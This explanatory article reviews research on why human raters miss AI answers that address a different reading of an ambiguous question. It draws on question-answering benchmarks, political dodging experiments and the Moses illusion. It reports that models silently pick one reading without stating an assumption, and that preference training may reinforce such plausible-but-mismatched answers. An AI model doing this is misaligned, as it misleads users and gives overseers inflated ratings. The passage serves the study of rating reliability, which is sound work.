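# Why human evaluators miss answers that address a different reading of the question

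## What is a misreading, and how does it differ from a wrong answer?

Many questions have more than one meaning. An AI system usually picks one meaning and answers that, but it does not always pick the one the asker had in mind. AI developers rely on people to judge the answers, both to compare systems and to train them. If those people overlook the mismatch, they can give full marks to an answer to the wrong question.

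*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), a paper on explaining the answers of question-answering systems, gives the example "Who wrote Howl's Moving Castle?" Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel, and Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed the 2004 animated film adaptation. Suppose a student with an essay due on the novel asks a chatbot this question and it replies, "Hayao Miyazaki wrote Howl's Moving Castle, and he also directed it." The answer is true of the film, but it doesn't help the student and may lead them to credit Miyazaki in the essay. The same answer would have been right for a film fan who asked the same question about the film.

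A *reading* of a question, also called an *interpretation*, is one thing the question could be asking, and the *intended reading* is the one the asker had in mind. A *misreading* occurs when an answer addresses any other reading, whether or not it is correct on that reading. A question is *ambiguous* if its wording supports two or more distinct readings, as the student's does. It is *underspecified* if it leaves out something the right answer depends on, such as a place, a date or a purpose. In a medical example from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a question about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that stops bleeding, omits that the bleeding follows a tonsillectomy. The two categories overlap, since the student's ambiguous question also left out the words "the novel", which would have made it clear. Much of the literature uses the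 terms interchangeably.

A question can have several possible answers without being ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are the capitals of different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once, though some are more specific than others. The paper also leaves out questions whose readings all lead to the same answer, where a system that picks the wrong reading does the asker no harm.

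The student could have received other bad answers, and they go wrong in different ways.

| Answer to the student, who means the novel | What kind of answer it is |
|---|---|
| "Diana Wynne Jones." | Correct on the intended reading |
| "Hayao Miyazaki." | A misreading, true of the film |
| "Toshio Suzuki wrote the film." | A misreading, and false as well (he produced it) |
| "Toshio Suzuki wrote the novel." | False, but on the intended reading |
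| "The film came out in 2004." | Off-topic: it answers no reading of the question |
| "Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel; Hayao Miyazaki wrote the film." | Open about the readings, and correct on both |

An evaluator can catch a false answer by checking the facts, and an off-topic one by comparing it with the question. If a student asks who wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*, the answer "Hayao Miyazaki" passes both checks, because he wrote the film's screenplay. To see the fault, the evaluator has to know whether the student meant the film or the novel.

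An answer that begins "If you mean the film" may still rest on a wrong guess, but the asker can see the guess and correct it. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which a model answers from retrieved documents, sorts such open responses by the number of possible readings. With two or three, the model lists each one with a short answer. With four to eight, it only lists them, and with more than eight, it asks what the user has in mind. All three end with a request for more information.

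*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) makes much the same distinction between misreadings and wrong answers in its catalogue of ways that chatbot conversations fail. In a "confidence trap", the system states something incorrect with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", the response serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that neither the user nor the system points this out.

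When researchers measure the two faults, one can also get worse while the other barely changes. Wen and colleagues deleted details from research questions and gave the shortened versions to "deep research agents", systems that search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. They then scored each report against criteria for the complete question. On one benchmark, the average score of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.39 to 0.21 when they removed all the important details. Across that benchmark and a second one combined, the share of its cited documents that supported the claims attached to them only fell from 71% to 69%, so a reader who checked only the citations would have seen little sign of a problem. In the tranexamic acid case, another agent's report shifted from throat surgery towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. An AI model did the scoring,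 and a vague answer that doesn't settle on any reading can also score low.

### What a rater has to do

A *rater* is a person, paid or volunteer, who judges answers and is usually not the one who asked the question. In the most familiar setup, the rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. In another, the rater gives each answer an overall score. Both kinds of judgement are called *preference ratings*, and evaluators use them to rank systems, as the public platform Chatbot Arena does.

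Developers also use raters' judgments to train models. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer, then adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher predictions. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues recount in *ASQA* (2022) that researchers applied this method early on to *long-form question answering*, where answers run to one or more paragraphs. If raters overlook a fault, the reward model won't penalize it either, and training may then reinforce it.

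To catch a misreading, a rater has to do three things:

1. **Have the intended reading in mind.** A rater who thinks only of the film has no reason to object to Miyazaki's name, and two raters may disagree about which work the student meant.
2. **Work out which reading the answer took.** The bare reply "Hayao Miyazaki" does not mention a film. The rater has to know who he is, or look him up. In a long answer the clue may sit in the third paragraph.
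3. **Let the difference count in the score.** A rater can see perfectly well that an answer concerns the film and still prefer it because it is thorough and well written, or because the instructions ask only about accuracy.

If a rater fails at any of these steps, a misread answer gets a good score, so the score alone cannot show where the rater went wrong. The *detection rate*, the share of misread answers that raters recognise as misread, depends on the first two steps. A preference rating depends on all three, so raters could have a high detection rate and still reward misreadings.

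### How often questions have more than one reading

How often misreadings occur depends on how many questions have competing readings, how often a system picks one without saying so, and how often that pick is wrong. Researchers have studied the first factor most thoroughly.

In *AmbigQA*, the standard source, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each. When workers found several answers, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing only as much as needed to make it unambiguous. For the development and test sets, two workers did this independently and a third checked the results. Over half of the questions in those sets had more than one answer.

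The other readings of a question are often hard to think of at first. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, 39% left open which event they referred to, 27% which property (such as whether a count of episodes includes the specials), and 23% which person or thing. Some questions fell into several groups. Min and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot ambiguous questions from the wording alone. It was right 67% of the time, against 60% for always giving the more common label. That model dates from 2020, but the crowdworkers had trouble too. For 24% of the questions, one of the two workers had missed an answer that the other found, or had included an invalid one. These workers had a search box and instructions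 to look for other readings, so anyone who judges an answer after a glance at the question is in a worse position to find them.

"Over half" is probably too high here, because the test portion over-represents difficult questions, as Min and colleagues point out, and many of the alternative answers do not conflict. When Lee and colleagues re-examined 1,679 of the questions under their stricter definition, they moved 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and only 15 the other way. Their counts imply that about a third of the questions originally labelled ambiguous lost that label. If that proportion held throughout, roughly one search question in three would be ambiguous in the strict sense. This estimate is rough because they chose their sample to balance the categories, not to measure how common each one is.

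Chatbot users may leave out more detail than people who type into a search engine. For *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had a language model label 500 real ChatGPT queries, and it marked more than 75% as underspecified, meaning they lacked enough detail for a concrete answer. This definition is loose because it includes many requests for which any sensible guess would satisfy the user.

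One remedy for ambiguity is to answer every reading at once. Stelmakh and colleagues built a dataset of such answers on top of AmbigQA: 6,316 ambiguous questions, each with at least one human-written answer, averaging about 65 words. They set four criteria for a good one:

- **Completeness:** it contains the short answer to every reading.
- **Comprehensiveness:** it explains why the question is ambiguous and how the answers relate to each other.
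- **Fluency:** it is coherent and reads well.
- **Attributability:** a source, in this case Wikipedia, supports it.

One example is the question "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" An answer that gave two names would be complete, but the reader also needs to know that a revolution replaced one ruler with the other that year. The writers worked from a list of the question's readings, which raters can also use for scoring. Even with the list, some writers left readings out during the first stage of their training, and they did consistently good work only after a live session that went through their mistakes.

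### How often systems answer without asking

An AI system could avoid most misreadings by asking what the user means. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested how often models do this. They gave 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models: six from OpenAI (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models had to answer the question in one condition and say whether it was ambiguous in another. Su and Cardie ran both conditions with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, sorted the responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

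Without the passages, seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest figure was 86%. The models asked clarifying questions in between 0.2% and 4.9% of responses. With the passages, eight models asked them less often and none asked them more often. Yet when the task was to judge the question, nine of the ten models labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones correctly, while GPT-4 labelled 15% correctly. Su and Cardie suspect that training on human ratings is responsible, since a model learns to produce whatever raters score as helpful, but their experiment does not test that explanation.

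The evidence for the "knowing" half of the title is weaker than the title suggests, because the models also flagged unambiguous questions as ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the unambiguous ones. The models may have asked few clarifying questions partly because their task was to answer directly. An answer that covered both the novel and the film would have counted as a plain answer, so the figures do not measure how often a model chose one reading without saying so.

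The models in that study are also well behind the current ones. Wen and colleagues have more recent evidence, and they did count stated assumptions separately from silent ones. When their questions lacked all the important details, the GPT-5.4 agent asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. It stated an assumption and continued in 8% to 33%, and showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 55% to 74%. The agent asked more often than the older models did, but the researchers had deliberately removed the details from these questions. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models find every answer to questions about names that several films, books or people share. GPT-5, with a search tool, found the full set of answers for 13% of these questions. It did so for only 21% of comparable questions without a shared name, so most of the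 shortfall has other causes.

It is much harder to say how often a silent pick is wrong, because these datasets do not record what the original asker wanted. Min and colleagues provide a little evidence from 15 cases in which their own model gave a single answer to a question with several. In four, the model had arguably chosen the most likely reading. In the other 11, they could not make a good case for one reading over another, so a system would mostly have to guess.

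Potts and Sudhof studied ChatGPT conversations from users with real purposes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found a silent mismatch in more than 7,600. When newer models, including GPT-5.4, answered a sample of 2,000 of the same prompts, the overall failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, but the silent mismatch remained one of the three most common kinds of failure. The category includes more than misread questions, and it was disproportionately common in creative writing. The AI annotators also had to infer what each user wanted from the conversation alone.

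## Do people notice when a speaker answers a different question?

Staged political debates provide the most direct test of whether people notice an answer to the wrong question. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) ran four experiments on dodging, their word for avoiding a question by answering a different one. Many listeners missed the dodge when the two questions were close in topic, but simple changes to the task made most of them catch it. Nobody in these experiments rated an AI answer, so how much they tell us about rating depends on which parts of the result would also hold for people reading text instead of listening to live speech.

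### Four experiments with one answer

All four experiments used the same script. One speaker answered a question about American education. The questioner then asked the first speaker's opponent, the debater, for his main concerns about either health care or the country's rising drug problem. The debater gave the same answer about health care in both cases. It began "I am glad you asked me about this" and went on to the many challenges facing America, the price of insurance, and the limits of government aid. The words "health care" first came up about two-thirds of the way through.

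Afterwards, listeners had to say whether the debater had been asked about education, health care, the drug problem or the War on Terror. If the question had been about drugs and a listener chose "the drug problem", Rogers and Norton counted the dodge as detected. The table gives the share of listeners who chose the right topic in each condition.

| Experiment and condition | Question about health care (the answer fits) | Question about drugs (the answer is a dodge) |
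|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no special instruction | 88% | 39% |
| Study 1, told to notice whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| Study 1, told to check whether the speakers answered | about 89% | 69% |
| Study 2 | 82% | 54% |
| Study 3 | 84% | 67% |
| Study 4, question not on screen | 85% | 39% |
| Study 4, question on screen | 95% | 88% |

(The 89% is a calculation from the paper's totals.)

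In Study 1, 333 people watched a four-minute video online. Among those who saw the dodge, 39% could identify the question when told only that questions would follow, 25% when told to attend to their feelings about the speakers, and 69% when told to watch whether the speakers answered. Rogers and Norton conclude that listeners judge the speaker by default and check for relevance only when prompted. They base the claim about the default on the lack of a significant difference between the 39% and the 25%, but with only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference. The evidence that telling people to check helps is much stronger, although 31% of the people told to check still chose the wrong question.

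Across the three groups, 55% of the people who saw the dodge chose a wrong option. Most of them, 40% of everyone who saw the dodge, chose health care, apparently because the debater's answer had convinced them that someone had asked him about it. Rogers and Norton point out that a person who remembers nothing still has a 25% chance of picking the right option, so their figures overstate how many people catch a dodge. The spread of wrong answers suggests that the overstatement is modest, since only 15% chose education or the War on Terror, or 7% to 8% for each. If people who guessed were spread evenly over the options, about the same share picked the drug problem, the correct option, by luck. In that case, roughly 37% of listeners remembered the question, compared with the 45% who chose it.

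Study 2 tested how far a speaker can stray from the question before listeners notice. In a laboratory, 243 people listened to an audio version, and some of them heard a question about the War on Terror. A separate group of 48 people rated each topic's similarity to health care on a seven-point scale, giving the drug problem 4.9 and the War on Terror 3.0. When the debater responded by talking about health care, 54% of listeners recalled the drug question and 70% recalled the terrorism question. The 70% was not significantly lower than the 82% who recalled the question when his answer fit it.

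Before the memory test, the listeners also rated how honest, likeable, capable and trustworthy the debater was, on a scale from 1 to 6. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question and 3.28 when he dodged the one about drugs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. His blatant dodge of the question about terrorism lowered his average to 2.75.

Listeners who remembered the question still did not penalize the near match, which complicates Rogers and Norton's claim that failing to notice a mismatch and failing to penalize it go hand in hand. About half of those who heard the drug question could name it, but they rated the debater almost the same as those who forgot it (a correlation of 0.08). Among listeners who heard the terrorism question, those who remembered it rated him clearly lower than those who forgot it (−0.49). Those who remembered the drug question may not have compared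 the answer with it, or they may have decided that health care was close enough. Raters could likewise remember the question and still not lower the score for a mismatch.

In Study 3, Rogers and Norton tested whether a smooth dodge might beat an honest but clumsy answer. They showed 275 people one of three videos in which a debater gave the same health care speech. He gave it fluently in answer to the health care question, fluently in answer to the drug question, or with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s in answer to the health care question. The fluent dodge averaged 3.24, close to the 3.31 for the fluent answer to the right question and higher than the 2.78 for the halting answer.

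This shows that listeners rewarded delivery more than relevance. Rogers and Norton included no halting version of the dodge, so the study can't show whether fluent delivery makes a dodge harder to notice. When the answer did fit the question, 84% of listeners recalled the question whether the delivery was fluent or halting. Written answers from an AI system rarely contain anything like an "um", so the half-point penalty for hesitation may have no close equivalent there.

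### What changes when the question stays in view

Of the four studies, Study 4 is the closest to a rater's situation. Rogers and Norton showed 288 people the videos from Study 1. For half of them, the text of each question stayed on the screen while the speaker answered, then disappeared before the memory test. Among people who saw the dodge, 88% of those shown the text identified the question, compared with 39% of those not shown it. The 88% was not significantly lower than the 95% who identified the question when the answer fit.

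Raters of AI answers can normally see the question above the answer, read at their own pace and look back at any time. If we take Study 4 at face value, we should therefore expect them to catch most answers to the wrong question.

The 88% is better read as an upper limit on how many people noticed the dodge. Rogers and Norton asked people what the question was, not whether the debater had answered it. People who have had a question in front of them throughout an answer will probably remember it whether or not they compared it with what the speaker was saying. Rogers and Norton also report no ratings of the debater for this study, and Study 2 gives a reason to expect that even fewer people would have penalized the dodge.

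The other reason is that the on-screen question was about the drug problem, and an answer about insurance costs doesn't fit it. Rogers and Norton note that broadcasters often display something vaguer, such as "the economy", and suspect that this could even help a dodge go unnoticed. Suppose an interviewer asks a candidate about unemployment, the candidate talks about inflation, and the caption reads "the economy". A viewer who checks the caption will find that the answer matches it. Rogers and Norton did not test this, but an ambiguous question has the same weakness as a vague caption. "Hayao Miyazaki" will still look like an answer to a rater who rereads "Who wrote Howl's Moving Castle?"

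The dodge in these experiments was in one way easier to catch than a misreading. A speech about the cost of insurance is off-topic when the question is about drugs, so listeners only had to remember the question and compare it with the answer. The debate listeners had a harder time in other ways, since they could not reread anything and had two speakers to follow.

In a small pretest for Study 1, Rogers and Norton gave 48 other people the debater's answer in writing and asked which of the four questions it fitted best. Of these readers, 94% chose health care. Since most readers could tell what the answer was about, the listeners who misidentified the question had most likely forgotten it rather than found the answer unclear.

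This result is encouraging because raters also have to work out which question an answer addresses. But the readers had to choose between four very different subjects, and the answer mentioned its subject twice, whereas an answer that is just the name "Hayao Miyazaki" doesn't mention its subject.

Other experiments show that people can miss odd messages even in writing. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had pairs of students chat by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Without their knowledge, another pair was chatting at the same time about a different cartoon. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software swapped partners between the two pairs, so messages meant for someone else appeared under the usual "Partner" label. The researchers had described the idea beforehand to 20 students and professors, who all expected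 people to notice.

Afterwards, each student had to say whether they had received messages intended for another person, and earned $3 for a correct answer. Galantucci and Roberts excluded six people whose answers contradicted each other. Of the remaining 34, 13 (38%) said they had not received any such messages. Some of the others may have been guessing, because 6 of 20 students in a control group whose chats had run normally also said they had received stray messages.

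The researchers then gave the transcripts to four judges, told them about the swaps and set no time limit. The judges recognised 35 of the 40 transcripts that contained swapped messages. A few of the chats contained no obvious clash, so the students' misses look slightly worse than they were. But most of the gap between the students and the judges probably comes from the difference in task. The students were busy finding colour differences between two versions of a picture or discussing which celebrity they would like to meet, while the judges were looking for swapped messages. Raters read a finished text to evaluate it, as the judges did, but like the students, they haven't been told that the messages may not match.

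Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, repeated the experiment with better control over what people saw. Participants discussed photographs of six historical figures, and the software replaced one message from each partner with a planted one. One planted message read "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me", although Oprah Winfrey was not in the picture. In other chats, the message implied that the partner was of the opposite sex, even though the two had met just before the chat. Of the 68 people who gave consistent answers, 26 (again 38%) failed to notice the planted message, even with the conversation on their screen.

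The researchers then told everyone that there had been a planted message and asked them to find it in the transcript. Of the 79 who tried, 54 picked the planted line, a reply that referred to it, or a line within three lines of either, including about half of the people who had just said that all their messages were genuine. So many of those who had missed the message could locate it once they were told it was there.

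People seem to notice even less in speech. In *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016), an accomplice said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a well-known linguistics example of a grammatical sentence with no meaning, in the middle of a friendly conversation. Of 30 participants, 20 said they had not noticed it, and they rated their confidence in that answer at 8.8 out of 10 on average. The researchers suspect that people let odd remarks go to keep a conversation pleasant, and that the pressure to do so is stronger face to face. Raters have no conversation partner to please, so the part of the failure that comes from politeness should carry over to them least.

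### When people have to give a verdict

Rogers and Norton did not ask their listeners whether the debater had answered the question. In several later studies, researchers did ask people for that kind of judgement, or measured how much an evasion harmed the speaker, and not all of their findings match the original result.

Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, describes two experiments by David Clementson in which a reporter interviewed an actor playing a politician with no obvious party. In some versions he answered every question, and in others he evaded one, either by switching topics or with a terse "no comment". Both kinds of evasion made viewers trust him less, among about 200 students and among about 200 other Americans with an average age of 57.

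In the staged debates, by contrast, a dodge to a similar topic did not hurt the speaker. The two results are consistent if Clementson's politician moved to a topic as far from the question as health care is from terrorism. If he moved to a similar one, they conflict, and Rogers and Norton's finding would be less general than it looks. The settings also differed. Clementson's viewers watched a reporter question one politician rather than a debate between two speakers.

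Clementson also found that people who identified with either party were more likely to spot the change of topic than people with no party, while strong Republicans were less likely to notice the refusal to comment. Rogers and Norton had found in Study 1 that voters in the 2008 presidential election missed the dodge as often as non-voters, though they acknowledge that turnout is a crude measure of political interest.

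In a later experiment by Clementson, described by Young (2021) in *Clementson research receives Top Paper honors*, 618 US voters watched an interview with a politician labelled as a Democrat or a Republican, then judged whether he had answered honestly or evaded the questions. The party label affected their judgements independently of what he said. A judgement about whether someone answered a question can therefore depend partly on what the judge thinks of the speaker.

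People can also see evasion that is not there. Ohio State University's *No, presidential candidates don’t usually dodge tough questions* (2016) describes Clementson's analysis of transcripts from 14 US presidential debates held between 1996 and 2012. Candidates accused a rival of evasion 54 times, and the rival had evaded the question in some way in at most 35% of those cases. Candidates have a motive to make such accusations, so this is weak evidence of how often a neutral rater would wrongly report evasion. Still, a high detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people object to answers that were fine. In the chat experiment, 30% of the control group reported stray messages that did not exist, even though they had no political motive to do so.

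The closest match to paid rating comes from datasets of political evasion. For *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) collected 3,574 questions to Romanian presidents, with the replies, from official transcripts. Three annotators with undergraduate training in psychology read each question next to its reply and assigned one of nine labels, such as an explicit answer, a partial answer, dodging or declining to answer. The labels fall into three broad classes: clear replies, clear refusals and "ambivalent" replies in between. The annotators passed a screening quiz, trained on worked examples and met three times with an expert to settle disagreements. They spent an average of 69 seconds per item.

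People did well under these conditions. On 85 items that the expert had labelled separately, the annotators put between 94% and 95% in the correct broad class. Someone who called every reply clear would probably have scored nearer 55%, since a little over half of the replies in the dataset were clear. The annotators also agreed with each other, scoring 0.84 for the broad classes and 0.68 for the nine labels on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

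Trained readers agreed least about deflection, Ștefan and Nisioi's label for replies in which the speaker stays near the topic but shifts to a different point. Agreement was 0.36, even though the readers had both the question and the reply in front of them and no other task. In Ștefan and Nisioi's example, a journalist asks whether forests are a matter of national security. The president replies that forests are a matter of national spirit, and that he is confident things will change for the better. The reply keeps the journalist's subject and much of the wording but doesn't answer the question about security. Of the nine labels, deflection most resembles a misreading.

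Annotators of American transcripts agreed less overall. *CLARITY*, the dataset whose categories Ștefan and Nisioi adopted, contains questions and answers from 287 White House interviews. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that agreement on *CLARITY* was 0.64 for the broad classes and 0.48 for the nine labels. Part of the gap may come from how multi-part questions were handled. ChatGPT was used to split them into separate items for *CLARITY*, while Ștefan and Nisioi discarded them. In both datasets, the annotators usually knew what the question was and only had to decide whether the politician had answered it, an advantage that raters of ambiguous questions lack.

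## Why is a near match easy to miss?

In the staged debates, listeners noticed the change of topic more often when a question about terrorism got an answer about health care than when a question about drugs did. Research on language and judgment suggests four reasons why people overlook a mismatch when the answer is close to the question. They may compare the two only roughly. They may assume that a reply is relevant because replies usually are. They may judge something easier than relevance, such as how well the answer reads. Or they may never realise that the question had a second meaning.

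More than one of these causes could affect the same rater, but they need different remedies. A reminder to check whether the answer fits the question should help a rater who compares roughly, trusts the reply or judges the prose. It should do little for a rater who has thought only of the same reading as the answer, because the answer does fit the question as that rater understands it.

### Partial matching

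If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", even if they know that the man in the story was Noah. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this *Moses illusion* in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be unanswerable, but people still fell for 52.3% of the faulty ones. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to mark true or false, people fell for 26.5%.

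People miss a wrong name more often when it has more in common with the right one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments, lists a Dutch study in which people overlooked 29% of closely related substitutes and 16% of more distant ones.

The usual explanation is *partial matching*. People compare a question with what they remember, and accept it once enough features overlap. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, point out that Moses and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible with a story about water. They also review earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit that are evidence against simpler explanations. People do not skip over the name, because they spent at least as long reading it when they missed the error as when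 they caught it. They have not forgotten the story either. Studying the relevant facts beforehand made people faster and more knowledgeable, but no better at catching the errors.

Speckmann and Unkelbach also checked the role of knowledge by asking 200 people for the correct names after they had answered a set of multiple-choice questions. People had fallen for 54% of the faulty questions overall, and for 52% of those where they knew the right name. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) found that even experts sometimes miss such errors in their own field. A rater who knows who wrote the novel and who made the film could therefore still accept the wrong one.

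People can also miss an error because it fits the setting. In experiments included in Büttner's table, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. Between 26% and 46% noticed that survivors are alive when the question described a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with between 73% and 93% when it described a bicycle crash. People expect burials after a plane crash, so the question sounds normal. An answer about the film of a book sounds just as normal after a question about the book.

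Evaluators can miss a near match because two different things share a name. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked people questions such as what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. Most people accepted the questions, although they knew that Louis was the jazz musician and Neil the astronaut. Shafto and MacKay suppose that the effect comes from similar sounds, but Büttner objects that the surname alone is a perfect match in this context, so similar sounds may not be the cause. If Büttner is right, it should be even harder to notice that an answer is about a film instead of the novel it was based on, because the two often share their whole title.

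If raters miss errors because of partial matching, they should miss fewer when they pay attention to the right word. Kamas and colleagues tested this by printing the critical name in capitals. Averaged over two experiments, people missed 25% of the errors with capitals and 34% without. Part of the improvement came from people being more willing to reject any question. In one experiment, the share of sound questions they called faulty rose from 4% to 9%.

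They also asked one group only to judge whether each question was faulty, without answering it. That group overlooked 38% of the errors, while a group that also had to answer overlooked 37%. The comparison is imperfect because only the second group could say "don't know". Still, the group that only looked for errors was no better at telling faulty questions from sound ones, and it wrongly rejected 11% of the sound ones, compared with 5% for the other group.

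Offering money helped little more. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered some students 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score on the 40 questions was worth €12. These students missed the error in an average of 8.1 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 9.6 among students who were offered no money.

Reminding people of the difference between the two names did help. Just before the question about the ark, Kamas and colleagues asked some people "What sea did Moses part?" People overlooked 30% of the errors after questions of this kind, compared with 41% after a question about something the two figures had in common and 42% after an unrelated one. The reminders did not make people more likely to reject sound questions.

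This suggests that a general warning about misreadings would help raters catch some of them, but would also lead raters to mark down some good answers. Reminding raters how the two readings differ should work better. However, a misread answer may contain no false detail for a rater to find, whereas a person who carefully compares the Moses question with the story of the ark will find one.

### The presumption of relevance

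If one person asks "Are you coming tonight?" and another says "I have an exam tomorrow", the first will take that as a no. To explain such exchanges, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed a theory, not based on an experiment, that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes saying relevant things. Listeners therefore tend to work out how a reply answers the question, and may not check whether it does.

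Speakers can exploit that expectation. The sociologist Steven Clayman studied more than 100 British and American news interviews for *Answers and evasions* (2001), and found that the features that make a reply sound like an answer also work when it isn't one. In one interview, the interviewer asked who would judge "good cause" in child support cases, and the guest replied "Child support offices." Those three words form a claim only when the listener fills in the rest from the question. Likewise, a rater who reads "Hayao Miyazaki" has to supply "wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*", and the name doesn't indicate which *Howl's Moving Castle* is meant.

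A speaker can disguise an evasion by reusing the question's words with a different meaning. In 1979 an interviewer asked the miners' union leader Arthur Scargill for the difference between his Marxism and a colleague's Communism. Scargill began "The difference is", then said that the press called him a Marxist and that he never had. In another interview, a reporter asked the anti-abortion campaigner Jill Knight how concerned she was about a proposal to shorten the time limit for abortions. Knight replied that the public was very concerned, but she meant concerned about late abortions.

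An AI system can produce the same effect without trying to evade the question. The answer "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*" repeats nearly all of the student's question, but in the answer the title refers to the film.

Another technique is to restate the question before answering it. In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, a journalist asked Dan Quayle why he hadn't made a better impression on senior Republicans. Quayle said the question was about whether he was qualified, and talked about his qualifications. In Clayman's invented version of the exchange, which leaves out the restatement, the reply plainly doesn't follow from the question. If a chatbot opens its answer by paraphrasing the request, a rater could easily check the answer against the paraphrase rather than the request.

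Clayman chose his examples to show how evasion works, and did not measure how many viewers missed it. The interviewers often caught it. When a spokesman for presidential candidate Ross Perot talked about campaign money instead of whether Perot would meet voters, the interviewer told him that he had "never answered my question". But interviewers watch for evasion, and they know what they meant to ask.

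Psychologists have tested whether the Moses illusion occurs because people notice the error and politely answer what the questioner must have meant. Reder and Kusbit told some people to ignore small errors and others to reject any question that contained one. People were faster and more accurate when told to ignore the errors. If they normally spotted an error and then overlooked it out of politeness, rejecting the question should have been easier, because it would have saved them a step. Speckmann and Unkelbach included a "can't say" option, or a more explicit version of it, with every question. In their first two experiments, people still fell for about half of the faulty questions.

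Both results are evidence against the politeness explanation, and Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that cooperative communication does not explain the illusion. That goes a little far, because a person who trusts the questioner may never look for an error, and an extra option on the list does not change that. Speckmann and Unkelbach themselves cite experiments in which people made fewer mistakes when something, such as a fishy smell, aroused their suspicion.

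If raters miss misreadings because they trust the answer, telling them to check it should help considerably. The debate results fit this prediction, since far more listeners could name the question when Rogers and Norton had told them to pay attention to whether the speakers answered it.

### Substitution

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in 2002 that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead, without noticing. They called this *attribute substitution*. A rater who has to decide whether a response answers what the person asked might instead decide whether it is a good text, which is easier because everything needed to judge that is on the page.

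In partial matching, the rater compares the answer with the question but gets the comparison wrong, whereas in substitution the rater never makes the comparison and might spot the misreading at once if asked about it. Substitution would explain why listeners to the debates rated a fluent speaker who dodged the question above a halting speaker who gave a relevant answer. But Rogers and Norton had asked for opinions of the speaker, so their listeners may simply have answered the question they were given.

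In Kahneman's theory, people answer first by quick intuition and sometimes correct that answer through slower deliberation. If that is how people avoid the Moses illusion, more time to think should help a lot. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) gave 100 people five seconds to answer each question while remembering a pattern of crosses. They then asked the same question again with no time limit and no pattern.

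People answered 20.4% of the faulty questions correctly at first, and 35.9% when they could take their time. They were wrong both times on 62.9% of them. Slightly more than half of the final correct answers had been correct from the start, so people sometimes avoided the error without deliberating. Across the experiments, people who fell for the illusion were less confident than usual, even under time pressure. Giving raters more time would therefore probably help only modestly, but low confidence might help identify answers worth rechecking. Nobody in these experiments swapped one question for another, so the results are about the speed of the judgement, not substitution itself.

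Readers might rely on cues such as ease of reading instead of checking a question properly. For *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz printed the Moses question in either a clear typeface or a pale, script-like one. Among 32 students, 88% of those given the clear type missed the error, compared with 53% of those given the difficult type. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a question about Joshua being swallowed by a whale (it was Jonah), the figures were 47% and 23%.

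These results suggest that people check easy-to-read text less carefully, but there are good reasons not to rely on them. The groups were small, and in the first experiment the difficult type did as much harm on a sound question as it did good on the flawed one, cutting correct answers from 88% to 53%. Difficult type was also claimed to help people solve mathematics problems, but *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. Song and Schwarz also varied how the question looked, whereas the worry about AI answers is mostly about how well they are written.

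### Unnoticed disambiguation

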